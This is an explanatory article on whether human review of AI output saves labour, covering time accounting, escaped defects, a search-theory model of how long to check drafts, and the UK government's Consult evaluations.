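# Does human review of AI output save effort?

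## What review consists of and how a saving is measured

Many organisations let an AI system produce the first version of a piece of work and require a person to check or approve it before anyone uses it. This arrangement is usually called a *human in the loop*. For example, a programmer reads code that an AI agent wrote, a doctor approves a prescription renewal that a program prepared, or a lawyer goes through a contract that an AI system drafted. *Review* is everything the person does between receiving the output and accepting it. Employers want the arrangement to save labour, and they keep the person in it because AI systems make mistakes. The saving therefore depends on how long the review takes and on what the reviewer misses.

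*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares two invented analysts who use the same AI model to write the same one-page brief, with figures from three companies' filings (the financial reports that listed companies must publish). Writing the brief by hand takes 90 minutes. One analyst checks the AI's draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and hands it over after 6 minutes with both wrong figures still in it. Measured by time alone, the first analyst saved 56 minutes and the second saved 84. The second analyst saved the extra 28 minutes by not checking the draft against the filings, and somebody else will have to deal with the wrong figures later.

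### The steps of review

The checking analyst read the draft, checked its figures against the sources, decided which to accept, and repaired the two that were wrong. The skimming analyst only read the draft and decided what to accept. Both could truthfully say they had reviewed the brief.

It helps to separate the steps because a better draft does not shorten them equally. A draft with no errors needs no repairs, but the reviewer has to finish checking it to know that. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases. They changed only an estimated 8.3% of the content and rated the drafts about as good as their own work, yet they reported no significant time saving. They were clinically responsible for every statement, so they had to verify each one. The study is small and relied on the physicians'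 own ratings of their time, but it shows why the number of edits is a poor measure of review effort.

Repairing AI output often means debugging it or asking the AI to revise it, rather than retyping a sentence. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) describes workers who hand a whole task to AI and then spend their time reviewing and debugging the result. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), which draws on participants' records of work with AI agents, 56.5% of 627 main outputs needed substantive revision. The AI made the changes after human feedback in about three quarters of those cases, and a person edited directly in about a fifth. When the AI makes the changes, the reviewer has to give instructions, wait, and then check the new version.

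### Full review, sampled review and approval without reading

In *full review* a person reads all of the output, while in *sampled review* a person reads a chosen part and accepts the rest unread. A pilot in Utah, where the health technology company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, has a plan to move from full to sampled review. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases. First, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Next, a clinician reviews each prescription soon after the AI has issued it. Finally, clinicians review a random sample. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, reports that physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and that about 10% go to random review afterwards.

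These phases protect patients to very different degrees. Approval in advance can stop a wrong renewal, but once the prescription has gone out, a reviewer can only try to correct the error. Under a 10% random sample, about nine in ten wrong renewals go unreviewed unless the AI itself has referred the case to a physician. The regulator can use the sample to estimate how often the system errs, but sampling does little to protect the individual patient.

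In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying a physician was still reviewing every decision. That is a fair answer about safety, but full review takes a physician's time for every renewal, which leaves the saving in doubt. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no robust evidence of benefit, with most outcome measures due only in later phases. Utah has since approved another pilot with three stages of physician review, for an AI from Nolla Health that writes initial acne prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

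A nominal reviewer can also approve output without reading it. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, the regulator's guidance on British data protection law, classes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on people as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the regulator expects the human to have real authority, understand the basis for the output and be able to override it, and rubber-stamping a recommendation does not count as meaningful involvement.

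### Counting the time

A fair comparison with unaided work needs all of the person's time, from receiving the task to handing over the finished product. With AI that time has four parts:

human time with AI = instructing + waiting + checking + repairing

Instructing includes writing the request and collecting the material the AI needs. Checking includes reading the output, comparing it with sources and deciding what to do with it. Repairing is listed separately because it happens only when the reviewer finds a fault. If a vendor advertises that its system writes a report in two minutes, those two minutes cover only the waiting, not the time spent instructing, checking or repairing.

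Time spent waiting for an AI tool is hard to count because people often do other work during it. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) reports interviews with 12 people at a large technology company whose AI tools kept them waiting for anything from 15 seconds to several minutes. A person can do little in 15 seconds, but many people start something else when they have several minutes. Developers in a trial by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, said they often worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Counting the whole wait would overstate the time spent using the AI, while counting none of it would leave out the time lost in switching between tasks.

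*Time saved* is the share of unaided time that the person no longer spends:

time saved = 1 − (average human time with AI ÷ average human time without AI)

The checking analyst's time saved is 1 − 34/90, or 62%, and the skimming analyst's is 93%. A negative value means that the AI made the work slower. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, people who handed over the entire task took 17.7% longer than people without AI, while those who used it for selected steps worked 24.3% faster. Part of the slowdown came from verifying and correcting the AI's work. The workers' expertise may also have contributed, because those with less of it were more likely to hand over the entire task.

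Averaging the proportional change in each task's time can give the opposite result from comparing average times. Suppose AI turns a 10-minute task into a 15-minute one and a 100-minute task into a 70-minute one. The average of the two ratios (1.5 and 0.7) shows a slowdown of 10%, but total time falls from 110 minutes to 85, a saving of 23%. Lijo recommends comparing average times, as the formula above does, because a manager who asks about saved hours wants to know the total. When Lijo reanalysed 246 programming tasks from METR's first developer trial, the slowdown was 19% using the typical proportional change and 24% using average hours.

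### Escaped defects and what they may cost

An *escaped defect* is an error that remains in the finished product after review. For Lijo, a defect is anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure, a failing software test or an invented citation. People working without AI also make errors, so the relevant number is the difference between escaped defects with AI and without it.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court files against legal requirements 24 to 34% faster with an AI assistant than without one, though for two of the requirements the difference in time could have been due to chance. They were also more accurate with the assistant, so there is no need to weigh the time saved against extra mistakes.

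Often one improves and the other gets worse. The *break-even defect cost* then gives the price at which they cancel out:

break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped defects per task

Suppose AI saves 18 minutes per task and lets through 3 extra defects per 100 tasks. Over 100 tasks the workers save 1,800 minutes, so the saving disappears if dealing with each extra defect takes 600 minutes, or ten hours. If each takes 200 minutes, the organisation is 1,200 minutes ahead. If each takes 900 minutes, it is 900 minutes behind. A wrong figure in a memo to the board could easily take ten hours to deal with, while a wrong colour on a slide never will. Lijo leaves it to the people who know the stakes to judge how much time a defect will take, and uses the same quantities in a model of how much checking is worth doing.

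The break-even cost is very sensitive to the count of defects. With 1 extra defect per 100 tasks it would be 1,800 minutes, with 6 it would be 300, and a trial with 100 tasks on each side is much too small to tell these apart. It also depends on what skimming is compared with. In the example of the two analysts, suppose each wrong figure counts as one defect and a brief written by hand has none. Skimming then saves 84 minutes over writing by hand but adds two defects, so it saves time overall if a wrong figure takes less than 42 minutes to sort out. Compared with properly checking the same draft, skimming saves only 28 minutes, and the break-even cost drops to 14 minutes. If a wrong figure takes half an hour to sort out, skimming takes less time overall than writing the brief by hand but more than checking the draft properly, so a firm that compares AI only with unaided work could easily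 settle for the wrong kind of review.

The person who saves time is often not the one who has to deal with the defects. *AI Debt* (2026) lists judges, teachers, managers, clients and colleagues among those who end up checking, correcting or rejecting AI work that was not verified enough.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The simplest way to estimate time saved is to ask people. In the survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), workers who had used generative AI in the previous week reported 3.8% less working time on average. About half reported a change near zero, and a few reported longer hours. Surveys can show this spread across many occupations, but they are less reliable on the size of the gain because respondents must imagine how long the work would have taken without AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate the benefit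 on simple tasks, and in METR's first trial, as Lijo notes, developers misjudged their own speedup by about 40 percentage points. It is also often unclear whether respondents have subtracted the time they spent on review. Workers in a survey covered by the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* reported saving about 11 hours a week and spending more than six on checking output, fixing mistakes and prompting again. If they had not already subtracted those six hours, the net saving is under five. Surveys of users also cannot count escaped defects, because people cannot report errors they did not notice.

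Software logs don't rely on memory and cover far more work, but they record activity without its purpose. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) tracked 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks and compared the tokens they used (the units of text by which AI providers bill) with their commits, or recorded code changes. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy token use was 39 to 240 times light use. The logs could not show whether the additional tokens went into useful analysis or failed attempts. Timestamps likewise can show how long a draft was open before someone sent it, but not whether that person read it. Logs are most useful when they track what happens to work after it leaves its author. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted while review time and bugs per developer grew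 several times faster.

Another method uses records of AI use and estimates how long the work would have taken without it. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) had the company's model, Claude, estimate the time with and without AI for 100,000 conversations. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken people about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI cut this by about 80%. The calculation leaves out any checking that users did after leaving the chat, so it may miss much of the review. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its own staff, measuring human time from the messages they typed and having a model guess the time without AI. By this measure, the work was 1.5 to 13 times faster with AI. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound, partly because people choose AI for the tasks that suit it, and partly because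 they use it for things they would otherwise have skipped. If someone uses AI to build a tool in one hour instead of ten, they save nine hours only if they would have built it anyway. Estimates of this kind are easy to produce and can follow a trend, but they rely on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI.

Randomised trials replace the guess with real unaided work. Chance decides which tasks or workers get AI, so the difference in average time is an effect of the AI. If experts then inspect the finished work without knowing which pieces involved AI, the difference in defects is too. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) reports a blind check of this kind. Teaching assistants on a university course wrote feedback with or without an AI draft, and three course experts who had taken no part in the experiment judged a subset of it in pairs, in random order, without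 knowing which piece came from the AI group. Even a good trial gives only averages, because each task is done once, with AI or without, and nobody sees how it would have gone the other way. Lijo calculates that the results of METR's first trial are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

Trials have also become harder to run. When METR began a new one in August 2025, more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. The tasks on which AI would help most were therefore the most likely to be left out, and METR thinks its results probably understate the gain. For the next round, it is considering options that include shorter and better-paid experiments, and fixed tasks that developers do not choose.

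## How much checking is worth doing

In Lijo's example, the analyst who did the checking found two wrong figures. Another hour might have turned up a third, or nothing. Lijo works out when a reviewer should stop by treating checking as a search for an error that may not be there. The mathematics comes from search theory, which Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s and rescue services later used to find people lost at sea.

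### Checking as a search

The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives the basic formula from an observer who travels at random over a stretch of sea and sees anything within a fixed distance. If the observer's path is divided into many short pieces, each piece has a small chance of passing the target, and the chance of missing it on the whole path is the product of the chances of missing it on each piece. With enough pieces, this product becomes an exponential curve. A path long enough to cover the area once has only a 63% chance of finding the target, because a random path crosses some places twice and never reaches others. Doubling the path's length raises the chance to 86%.

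Lijo uses the same curve for a reviewer looking for a defect in an AI draft. If the draft contains one, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

chance of finding the defect = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

where κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. If κ is 5 minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of defects in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15. The first few minutes of checking achieve the most.

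The other quantities are the AI's error rate q (the share of drafts that contain a defect), the R minutes it takes to repair a defect the reviewer finds, and the c minutes of work that an escaped defect adds later. In the basic model, a draft has at most one defect that matters, and repairs always work. The reviewer decides in advance how long to check, uses all of that time, and wants to minimize the total minutes spent, including those someone else will spend on escaped defects.

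### When to stop

The expected cost of checking a draft for V minutes is

expected cost = V + q × (chance of finding × R + chance of missing × c)

One more minute of checking costs a minute. It is worth spending if it saves more than a minute on average, which depends on how likely it is that a defect is still there. After V minutes, the probability that the draft has a defect the reviewer has not found is q × exp(−V/κ). Such a defect turns up in the next minute with a probability of about 1/κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The reviewer should therefore go on until

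q × exp(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ = 1

Solving this for V gives the best checking time:

V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and q† is a threshold error rate. If the AI's error rate is below q†, even the first minute of checking takes more effort than it saves, so the best checking time is zero.

Lijo's example has κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so a defect takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and ten hours to deal with if it escapes. The threshold is then 5/590, or 0.85%, and the formula gives these results:

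| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Share of defects found | Drafts with an escaped defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | none | 0.5% |

At an error rate of 10%, sending every draft out unchecked leads to an average of 60 minutes of later trouble per draft, while checking each one for 12.3 minutes reduces the total, including the checking, to about 18 minutes. At 1%, the best amount of checking saves about four seconds per draft, so the reviewer may as well skip it.

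The threshold q† depends heavily on how much time an escaped defect wastes. If it wastes one hour instead of ten, q† rises to 10%, and even a draft from an AI that is wrong one time in ten isn't worth checking. If it wastes 100 hours, q† falls to 0.08%, and the same AI's drafts are worth about 24 minutes of checking each.

Lijo's formula treats a draft as a single place to search. Koopman (1957), in *The Theory of Search*, dealt with many places, some more likely than others to hold the target. *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (2022) gives the solution for the exponential curve, in which places whose probability is below a threshold get no effort and the rest get effort that grows with the logarithm of their probability. After the searcher has followed this plan for a while, every place searched is equally likely to hold a missed target, so further effort should be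 spread evenly among them. A reviewer who knows that the AI copies figures reliably but often miscalculates margins should therefore start with the margins, and turn to the copied figures only when the margins are no longer more likely to contain an error.

### What a better model changes

In the first three rows of the table, the AI's error rate q falls from 30% to 1%, but the share of drafts that go out with a defect stays at 0.85%. This is because the reviewer stops when another minute of checking is no longer worthwhile, and that point depends only on the chance that a defect remains. The reviewer reaches it sooner with a better model, so while q is above the threshold q†, improving the model shortens review without reducing defects in the finished product. The product improves only when q falls below q†, where the reviewer doesn't check at all and every defect the AI makes goes out.

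The time saved in review also grows more slowly than one might expect from accuracy scores. As long as the error rate stays above the threshold, each tenfold fall removes 2.3κ minutes of checking. In the example, going from 90% accuracy to 99% therefore saves 11.5 minutes. Going from 99% to 99.9% is another tenfold fall in errors, but it saves less than one minute because hardly any checking was left at 99%.

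Making the output easier to check does more for quality. Suppose that linking each figure to its source cuts κ from 5 minutes to 2.5. The threshold and the share of drafts with an escaped defect both halve to 0.42%. At an error rate of 10%, the best checking time drops from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. At 1%, it rises from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because checking is now fast enough to justify doing more of it. An organisation choosing between a more accurate model and one whose output is easier to verify would have good reason to consider the second, at least while it still reviews every draft.

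### How many clean drafts it takes to drop review

To use the formula, the organisation has to estimate the error rate by auditing drafts. If the true rate were q†, the chance of finding k drafts in a row without a defect would be (1 − q†)^k. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below q†, the organisation needs this chance to be no more than 5%, which takes about 3/q† clean drafts. In the example, that is 352 drafts of the same kind of task, all without a defect.

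These audits have to be more thorough than ordinary review, because a 12-minute check misses 8% of defects and would pass some bad drafts as clean. On the same search curve, finding 99% of defects takes 23 minutes per draft, so 352 audits would take about 135 hours. The number of clean drafts needed rises with the harm an escaped defect does, reaching almost 3,600 if a defect wastes 100 hours. A new version of the model may also err at a different rate and need its own audit.

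The rule also applies to Utah's prescription pilot, in which physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class. If all 250 were correct, the regulator could be 95% confident that fewer than 1.2% of renewals in that class are wrong. That may be good enough for a drug where a wrong renewal means a wasted trip to the pharmacy, but 250 is probably too few for a drug where it could put a patient in hospital.

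### The cost of over-trust

*Over-trust* means believing that the AI errs less often than it does. A reviewer who believes the error rate is 1% when it is really 10% checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3. The reviewer also makes fewer repairs, and so finishes each draft about 12 minutes sooner. But defects now escape review in 8.5% of drafts, and when the time they take up later is included, the average total rises from 18 minutes per draft to 52.

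A reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m, but still does some checking, loses a total of κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft. In the example, that is 33.5 minutes for a factor of ten. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate by a factor of ten checks for too long but loses only 7 minutes, so when the rate is uncertain, it is safer to assume that it is high.

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude checked briefs like the one in the analysts' example, each with nine figures from filings too recent for Claude to have seen in training. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. Claude could look up one line of a company's statement at a time, and was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore takes 27 minutes, which is better than checking none if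 the error rate is above 4.5%.

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but it almost always checked either every figure or none. At 2%, about three quarters of reviews involved no lookups. At 5%, just over half covered every figure, and from 10% upwards all of them did. The formula predicts a gradual increase. The reviewer skipped some useful partial checks, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors, but with the time values used here they would have saved only a few minutes per draft.

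Lijo then gave the AI reviewer 40 drafts with an error rate of 30% but told it the rate was 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of them, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo gave it the true rate for the same drafts, no errors escaped. Based on the times given in its instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of later work. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the errors escaped because it did not look. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

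Skipping the check was the right response to a 3% error rate at those prices, so the experiment mostly shows how badly a reviewer can perform when it acts on a false error rate. The experiment tested one AI model and no people, and the model's instructions stated the costs. It also relied on planted errors, because the model that wrote the drafts, Claude Haiku 5.5, made none in 140 briefs. By the audit rule, 140 clean briefs put Haiku's error rate below 2.1%, well under the 4.5% at which a full check is worth doing, so reviewing its drafts was a waste. In a separate comparison on 20 briefs, having Haiku write and Sonnet review took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and the review corrected nothing.

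### Where the model may fail

The exponential curve describes a random search. If the searcher instead covers the area in neat parallel paths and never overlooks anything in range, the chance of success rises in a straight line until it reaches 100%. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, Koopman thought that real searches lie between these two cases. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, De Guenin (1961) wrote that the exponential assumption seemed fairly realistic for many military purposes but had definite drawbacks for others. He gave a method that works with any curve.

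Comparing nine figures with nine lines in a filing is close to an orderly search. The reviewer in Lijo's experiment caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When a search can be finished, a thorough reviewer can reduce escaped defects to zero, and the fixed rate of 0.85% no longer applies. If the share of errors caught rises in a perfectly straight line with checking time, it is also best to check everything or nothing, because each minute of checking is worth as much as the last. The exponential curve probably suits a long argument or a piece of code better, because the reviewer can read every line and still miss the mistake.

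Lijo also tried curves on which defects get harder or easier to find as checking goes on. The best checking time then no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of escaped defects changes as the model improves. In another version, reviewers stop as soon as they find a defect. With a poor model they often finish early, so it makes sense to plan a longer search. A better model then makes the product slightly worse, because 0.84% of drafts go out with a defect at an error rate of 2%, compared with 0.60% at 30%. However, Lijo proves that on any detection curve an over-trusting reviewer spends no more time than a well-informed one and lets through at least as many defects.

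A more basic objection is that reviewers do not know the numbers the formula needs. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026, reprinted by the Kansas Press Association), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, describes a "verification burden", the time and mental energy people spend deciding whether AI output is accurate and appropriate. People generally know when something they are writing is done, but a reviewer does not know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it might take, and so has no obvious point to stop.

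The model already allows for reviewers not knowing where the error is, because the exponential curve describes that kind of search. But reviewers would struggle to know when to stop, because the stopping rule depends on q, κ and c, and few reviewers could put a number on any of them. An organisation could estimate them from audits and give reviewers a time budget for each kind of task, but an individual looking at one polished draft has to guess.

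Feigh also notes that airport screeners miss rare threats more often than common ones, because they easily conclude that a rare threat is absent. Lijo's model keeps κ the same however rare errors become. If κ doubled to 10 minutes because reviewers of a very accurate AI system had become less alert, the threshold would double to 1.7%, and so would the rate at which defects get past a well-informed reviewer. Feigh adds that finding an error begins another round of correcting and rechecking, whereas the model assumes that one repair is always enough. The formula may therefore overstate how well review works for highly accurate systems. Lijo's experiment could not test this because it had almost no defective drafts at low error rates.

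### Whether workers check as much as they should

People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five online experiments in which 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, the display also highlighted the AI's path through the maze, which made the suggestion easier to check.

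In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could see the AI's path. In the smallest, which they could easily solve themselves, seeing the path made no difference. The researchers expected it to help in medium-sized mazes too, but found no clear effect. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") was more work to follow than a highlighted path, and people who got the list accepted more wrong suggestions. In an exploratory test, the display marked where the AI's path had gone through a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit.

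In an experiment with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. These results fit the model, in which lower κ and higher c both lead to fewer escaped defects, but they don't show that people check the right amount. Checking is also unusually rewarding in mazes, because a wrong path always crosses a wall, which anyone who follows the path can see. A wrong figure in a brief has no such visible sign of error.

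*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) adds the choice of whether to use the AI at all. The worker in its model decides how much of the work to hand over and how hard to check it. The best choice is always one of three: doing the task by hand, handing it over unchecked, or handing it over and checking. For any given amount of checking, the worker's gain rises or falls in a straight line with the share handed over, so the best share is everything or nothing. Two workers with almost the same ability to spot errors can therefore work in very different ways.

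In this model, a better AI can lower the quality of the work because people who are bad at spotting its errors may stop doing the task themselves. A small improvement in a worker's checking skills can also lower quality if it makes delegation attractive without making it safe. Both can happen even when workers judge the AI accurately, although Huang and colleagues find that over-optimistic beliefs make the problem worse.

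The paper applies its model to one clinician who read chest X-rays with and without AI output, to illustrate how the model could use real data rather than to test it. With AI output, the clinician took 32% less time and got every finding right in 15 of 38 cases (39.5%), compared with 17 (44.7%) without it. The model estimates that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors and would do better without the AI. But the two-case difference in accuracy could easily be chance.

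The two models differ most in whose losses the worker considers. Lijo's reviewer counts the full loss from an escaped defect, even if somebody else bears it. In Huang and colleagues' model, workers consider only their own gains and losses, which are usually smaller than the employer's. Suppose the organisation loses 600 minutes to an escaped defect but the reviewer loses only 60. By Lijo's formula, the reviewer's personal threshold for checking is then 10% instead of 0.85%, so drafts from an AI that is wrong one time in ten go out unchecked, even though the reviewer knows the error rate. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding people for the checking itself makes them more likely to do it, provided the employer can observe the checking.

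## When output is grouped: do reviewers still read every item?

*Grouped output* is a set of AI outputs, or of items an AI has sorted, that a reviewer sees arranged by theme or similarity. The reviewer can read every item in a group, or read only the group's label and a few examples and accept the rest. The finished work may look the same either way, which makes checking hard for employers to see and therefore hard to reward.

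Some of the best evidence on what reviewers do comes from the British government. It runs about 600 public consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, and officials or contractors have usually sorted the answers by hand. The Incubator for AI, a team of government engineers, has built a tool called Consult to sort them and has timed people as they checked its output.

### How Consult works

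When officials sort responses by hand, they read some to draw up a list of themes, then go through all of them and mark which themes each one mentions. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes how Consult divides this work between the AI and its users. The AI first proposes themes from all the answers to a question. Officials who know the policy then decide which themes to keep, merge, split or reword. Once they approve the list, the AI assigns each answer to one or more themes, and a reviewer can check the result. The reviewer sees one answer at a time beside the list of themes, with the AI's choices already ticked, and corrects any that look wrong.

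If the AI assigns one answer to the wrong theme, a count is off by one, but a theme that is badly defined or missing from the list can cause the same error in hundreds of answers. Officials can correct a bad definition in one go, but they usually have to read answers to discover that a theme is missing.

### The Scottish evaluation

Consult's first live test, which the Incubator reported in March 2025, used a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The consultation had six open questions and over 2,000 responses. Six expert reviewers divided the answers between them and checked every one. The median check took 23 seconds, and 77% took less than a minute. Reviewers left the AI's themes unchanged for 60% of answers.

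The reviewers' corrections changed how some themes ranked, although Makinson and colleagues conclude that they had a negligible effect on the rankings, which matter more to policy than exact counts. On one question, the AI put 318 answers under its most common theme and 277 under the second most common. After review, the counts were 250 and 329, so the two themes swapped places. On four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places.

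Many of the errors came from a few themes. On the question where the top two swapped places, 84 of the 148 removals were from the theme the AI had ranked first. Reviewers could have found that problem without reading everything. Checking a random sample of 100 of the theme's 318 answers would take about 40 minutes and would show that roughly a quarter did not belong there, give or take 9 percentage points. Officials could then rewrite the theme's description and have the AI sort the answers again. Makinson and colleagues similarly suggest trying the mapping on a small sample before officials sign off the themes.

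Missing themes are harder to find this way. Reviewers added the label "Other" to 14% of answers, while the AI hardly ever used it. Some of those labels were mistakes, and others recorded a negative opinion that fitted no other theme. But when the reviewers looked again, they often found that an answer matched a theme in the AI's original long list that had been dropped at sign-off. They concluded they should have trusted the AI's list more and changed it less.

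The 23 seconds do not include signing off the list of themes, which the officials found demanding and slow. Several times, they read a short and a long list with sample answers, discussed them as a group, and waited for an engineer to produce a new version. Each round was as hard as the last. They felt the list had to be perfect because they could not change it afterwards. Makinson and colleagues do not report how long this took in total. They note that drawing up themes by hand is also hard work, but they judged this sign-off process too laborious to repeat in future consultations.

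The reviewers said Consult had saved them a lot of time. They wanted to stop checking every answer, but they did not yet trust the AI enough to accept its output without any human checks.

### The evaluation at the Department for Work and Pensions

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), published in August, was much larger. It used a consultation on health and disability benefits with 17 open questions. Its 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers. Two reviewers independently checked each of 17,000 answers, and one reviewer checked each of the other 70,738. The median check took 19 seconds. In the single-reviewer part, reviewers left 73% of the AI's mappings unchanged.

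DWP tested Consult on part of the responses to find out whether it could use the tool on the full set. After the consultation closed, reviewers checked a sample of 200 more answers per question and again left 73% unchanged, which suggested that the themes still suited the later responses.

### Do the timings fit full reading?

Nineteen seconds sounds short, but many of the answers were only a sentence or two. The psychologist Marc Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, put the average speed of silent reading at 238 words a minute for English non-fiction, or about four words a second. Both evaluations give the average length of the answers by how long reviewers spent on them, which makes a rough test possible:

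| Time spent on the answer | Scotland: average length | Time needed to read it | DWP: average length | Time needed to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 seconds | 12 words | 3 seconds | 14 words | 4 seconds |
| 5–10 seconds | 20 words | 5 seconds | 21 words | 5 seconds |
| 10–20 seconds | 35 words | 9 seconds | 33 words | 8 seconds |
| 20–30 seconds | 48 words | 12 seconds | 44 words | 11 seconds |
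| 30–40 seconds | 68 words | 17 seconds | 52 words | 13 seconds |
| 40–60 seconds | 90 words | 23 seconds | 60 words | 15 seconds |
| Over 60 seconds | 138 words | 35 seconds | 70 words | 18 seconds |

In every row, reviewers had time to read an answer of average length. Checks of under five seconds left only a second or two after reading to compare the answer with the themes. In checks of more than 20 seconds, reading took up about half the time or less. Reviewers also tended to make more changes when they spent longer. These timings are consistent with reviewers reading every answer.

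In DWP's fastest checks, reviewers changed an average of 0.40 themes per answer, compared with 0.07 in Scotland. The DWP figure looks odd, because it is hard to read 14 words, look through a list of themes and change a tick in under five seconds. Reviewers may have gone back to some answers later. The timings would miss this, because the software recorded only when each answer first appeared on the screen, and the Incubator counted the time until the next answer appeared as checking time.

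Reviewers could also have skimmed long answers without the averages showing it. Suppose a reviewer spends between 10 and 20 seconds on each of ten answers, nine with 20 words and one with 150. The average length is 33 words, the same as in the DWP row. But the long answer takes 38 seconds to read, so the reviewer could have read at most about half of it. Dividing each answer's word count by the time spent checking it would show how often reviewers checked an answer too quickly to have read all of it.

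The setting encouraged full reading. The protocol required reviewers to check every answer they received, the software showed each one on the screen, and the aim was to find out how well the AI had done. An official with a deadline and a finished dashboard of themes may well read less. The two evaluations suggest that people can check all of the AI's sorting at about three answers a minute, but they don't show whether people would do so in ordinary use.

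### Is checking faster than sorting by hand?

Neither evaluation timed people sorting the answers without AI, so neither shows how much time the checking saved. An earlier test did time unaided work, according to *Consult*, a public record of the tool from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Two policy advisers each sorted 200 answers to each of three questions. The record gives the human time as six hours and the AI's as three minutes.

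The AI's three minutes exclude sign-off and checking. The six hours are more useful, although it is unclear from the record whether they are the time for one adviser or both. If one adviser took six hours to sort 600 answers, each answer took 36 seconds. If six hours is the total for both, each adviser spent 18 seconds per answer. Checking the AI's themes at 19 to 23 seconds per answer could therefore take anywhere from 47% less time to 28% more than an adviser took to sort the answers.

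Even this comparison probably favours the AI, because it compares median checking times with an average sorting time. More than a fifth of the checks took over a minute. If those averaged 90 seconds, the average for all checks was probably above 30 seconds. On the other hand, the advisers also had to judge whether each answer was relevant and whether it supported the proposal, which Consult's later reviewers did not. The tests also used different consultations, so they don't give a reliable estimate of the saving. But full review may well save little here, since people have to read the answer whether they are sorting it or checking it.

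In one consultation, officials used Consult, and DSIT's *Digital Inclusion Action Plan summary of responses* (2025) states that they also read all 800 responses in full. The Incubator's *Insights* page reports that the AI helped the team identify the main themes faster, but that they still had to read every response to write the report. Large savings are more likely when people leave some responses unread, but that may raise legal objections because public bodies are supposed to consider what each respondent wrote.

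### Twenty-two hours for 50,000 responses

The best-known claim about Consult comes from the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water sector in England and Wales. The government announced in *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results. Horton (2025) repeated the figure in *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days* and contrasted it with weeks of manual sorting.

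Checking 50,000 responses once, at 19 to 23 seconds each, would take about 260 to 320 hours. That estimate is too low, because Consult's timings are for one answer to one question, and the commission's questionnaire had 73 questions, many of them open-ended.

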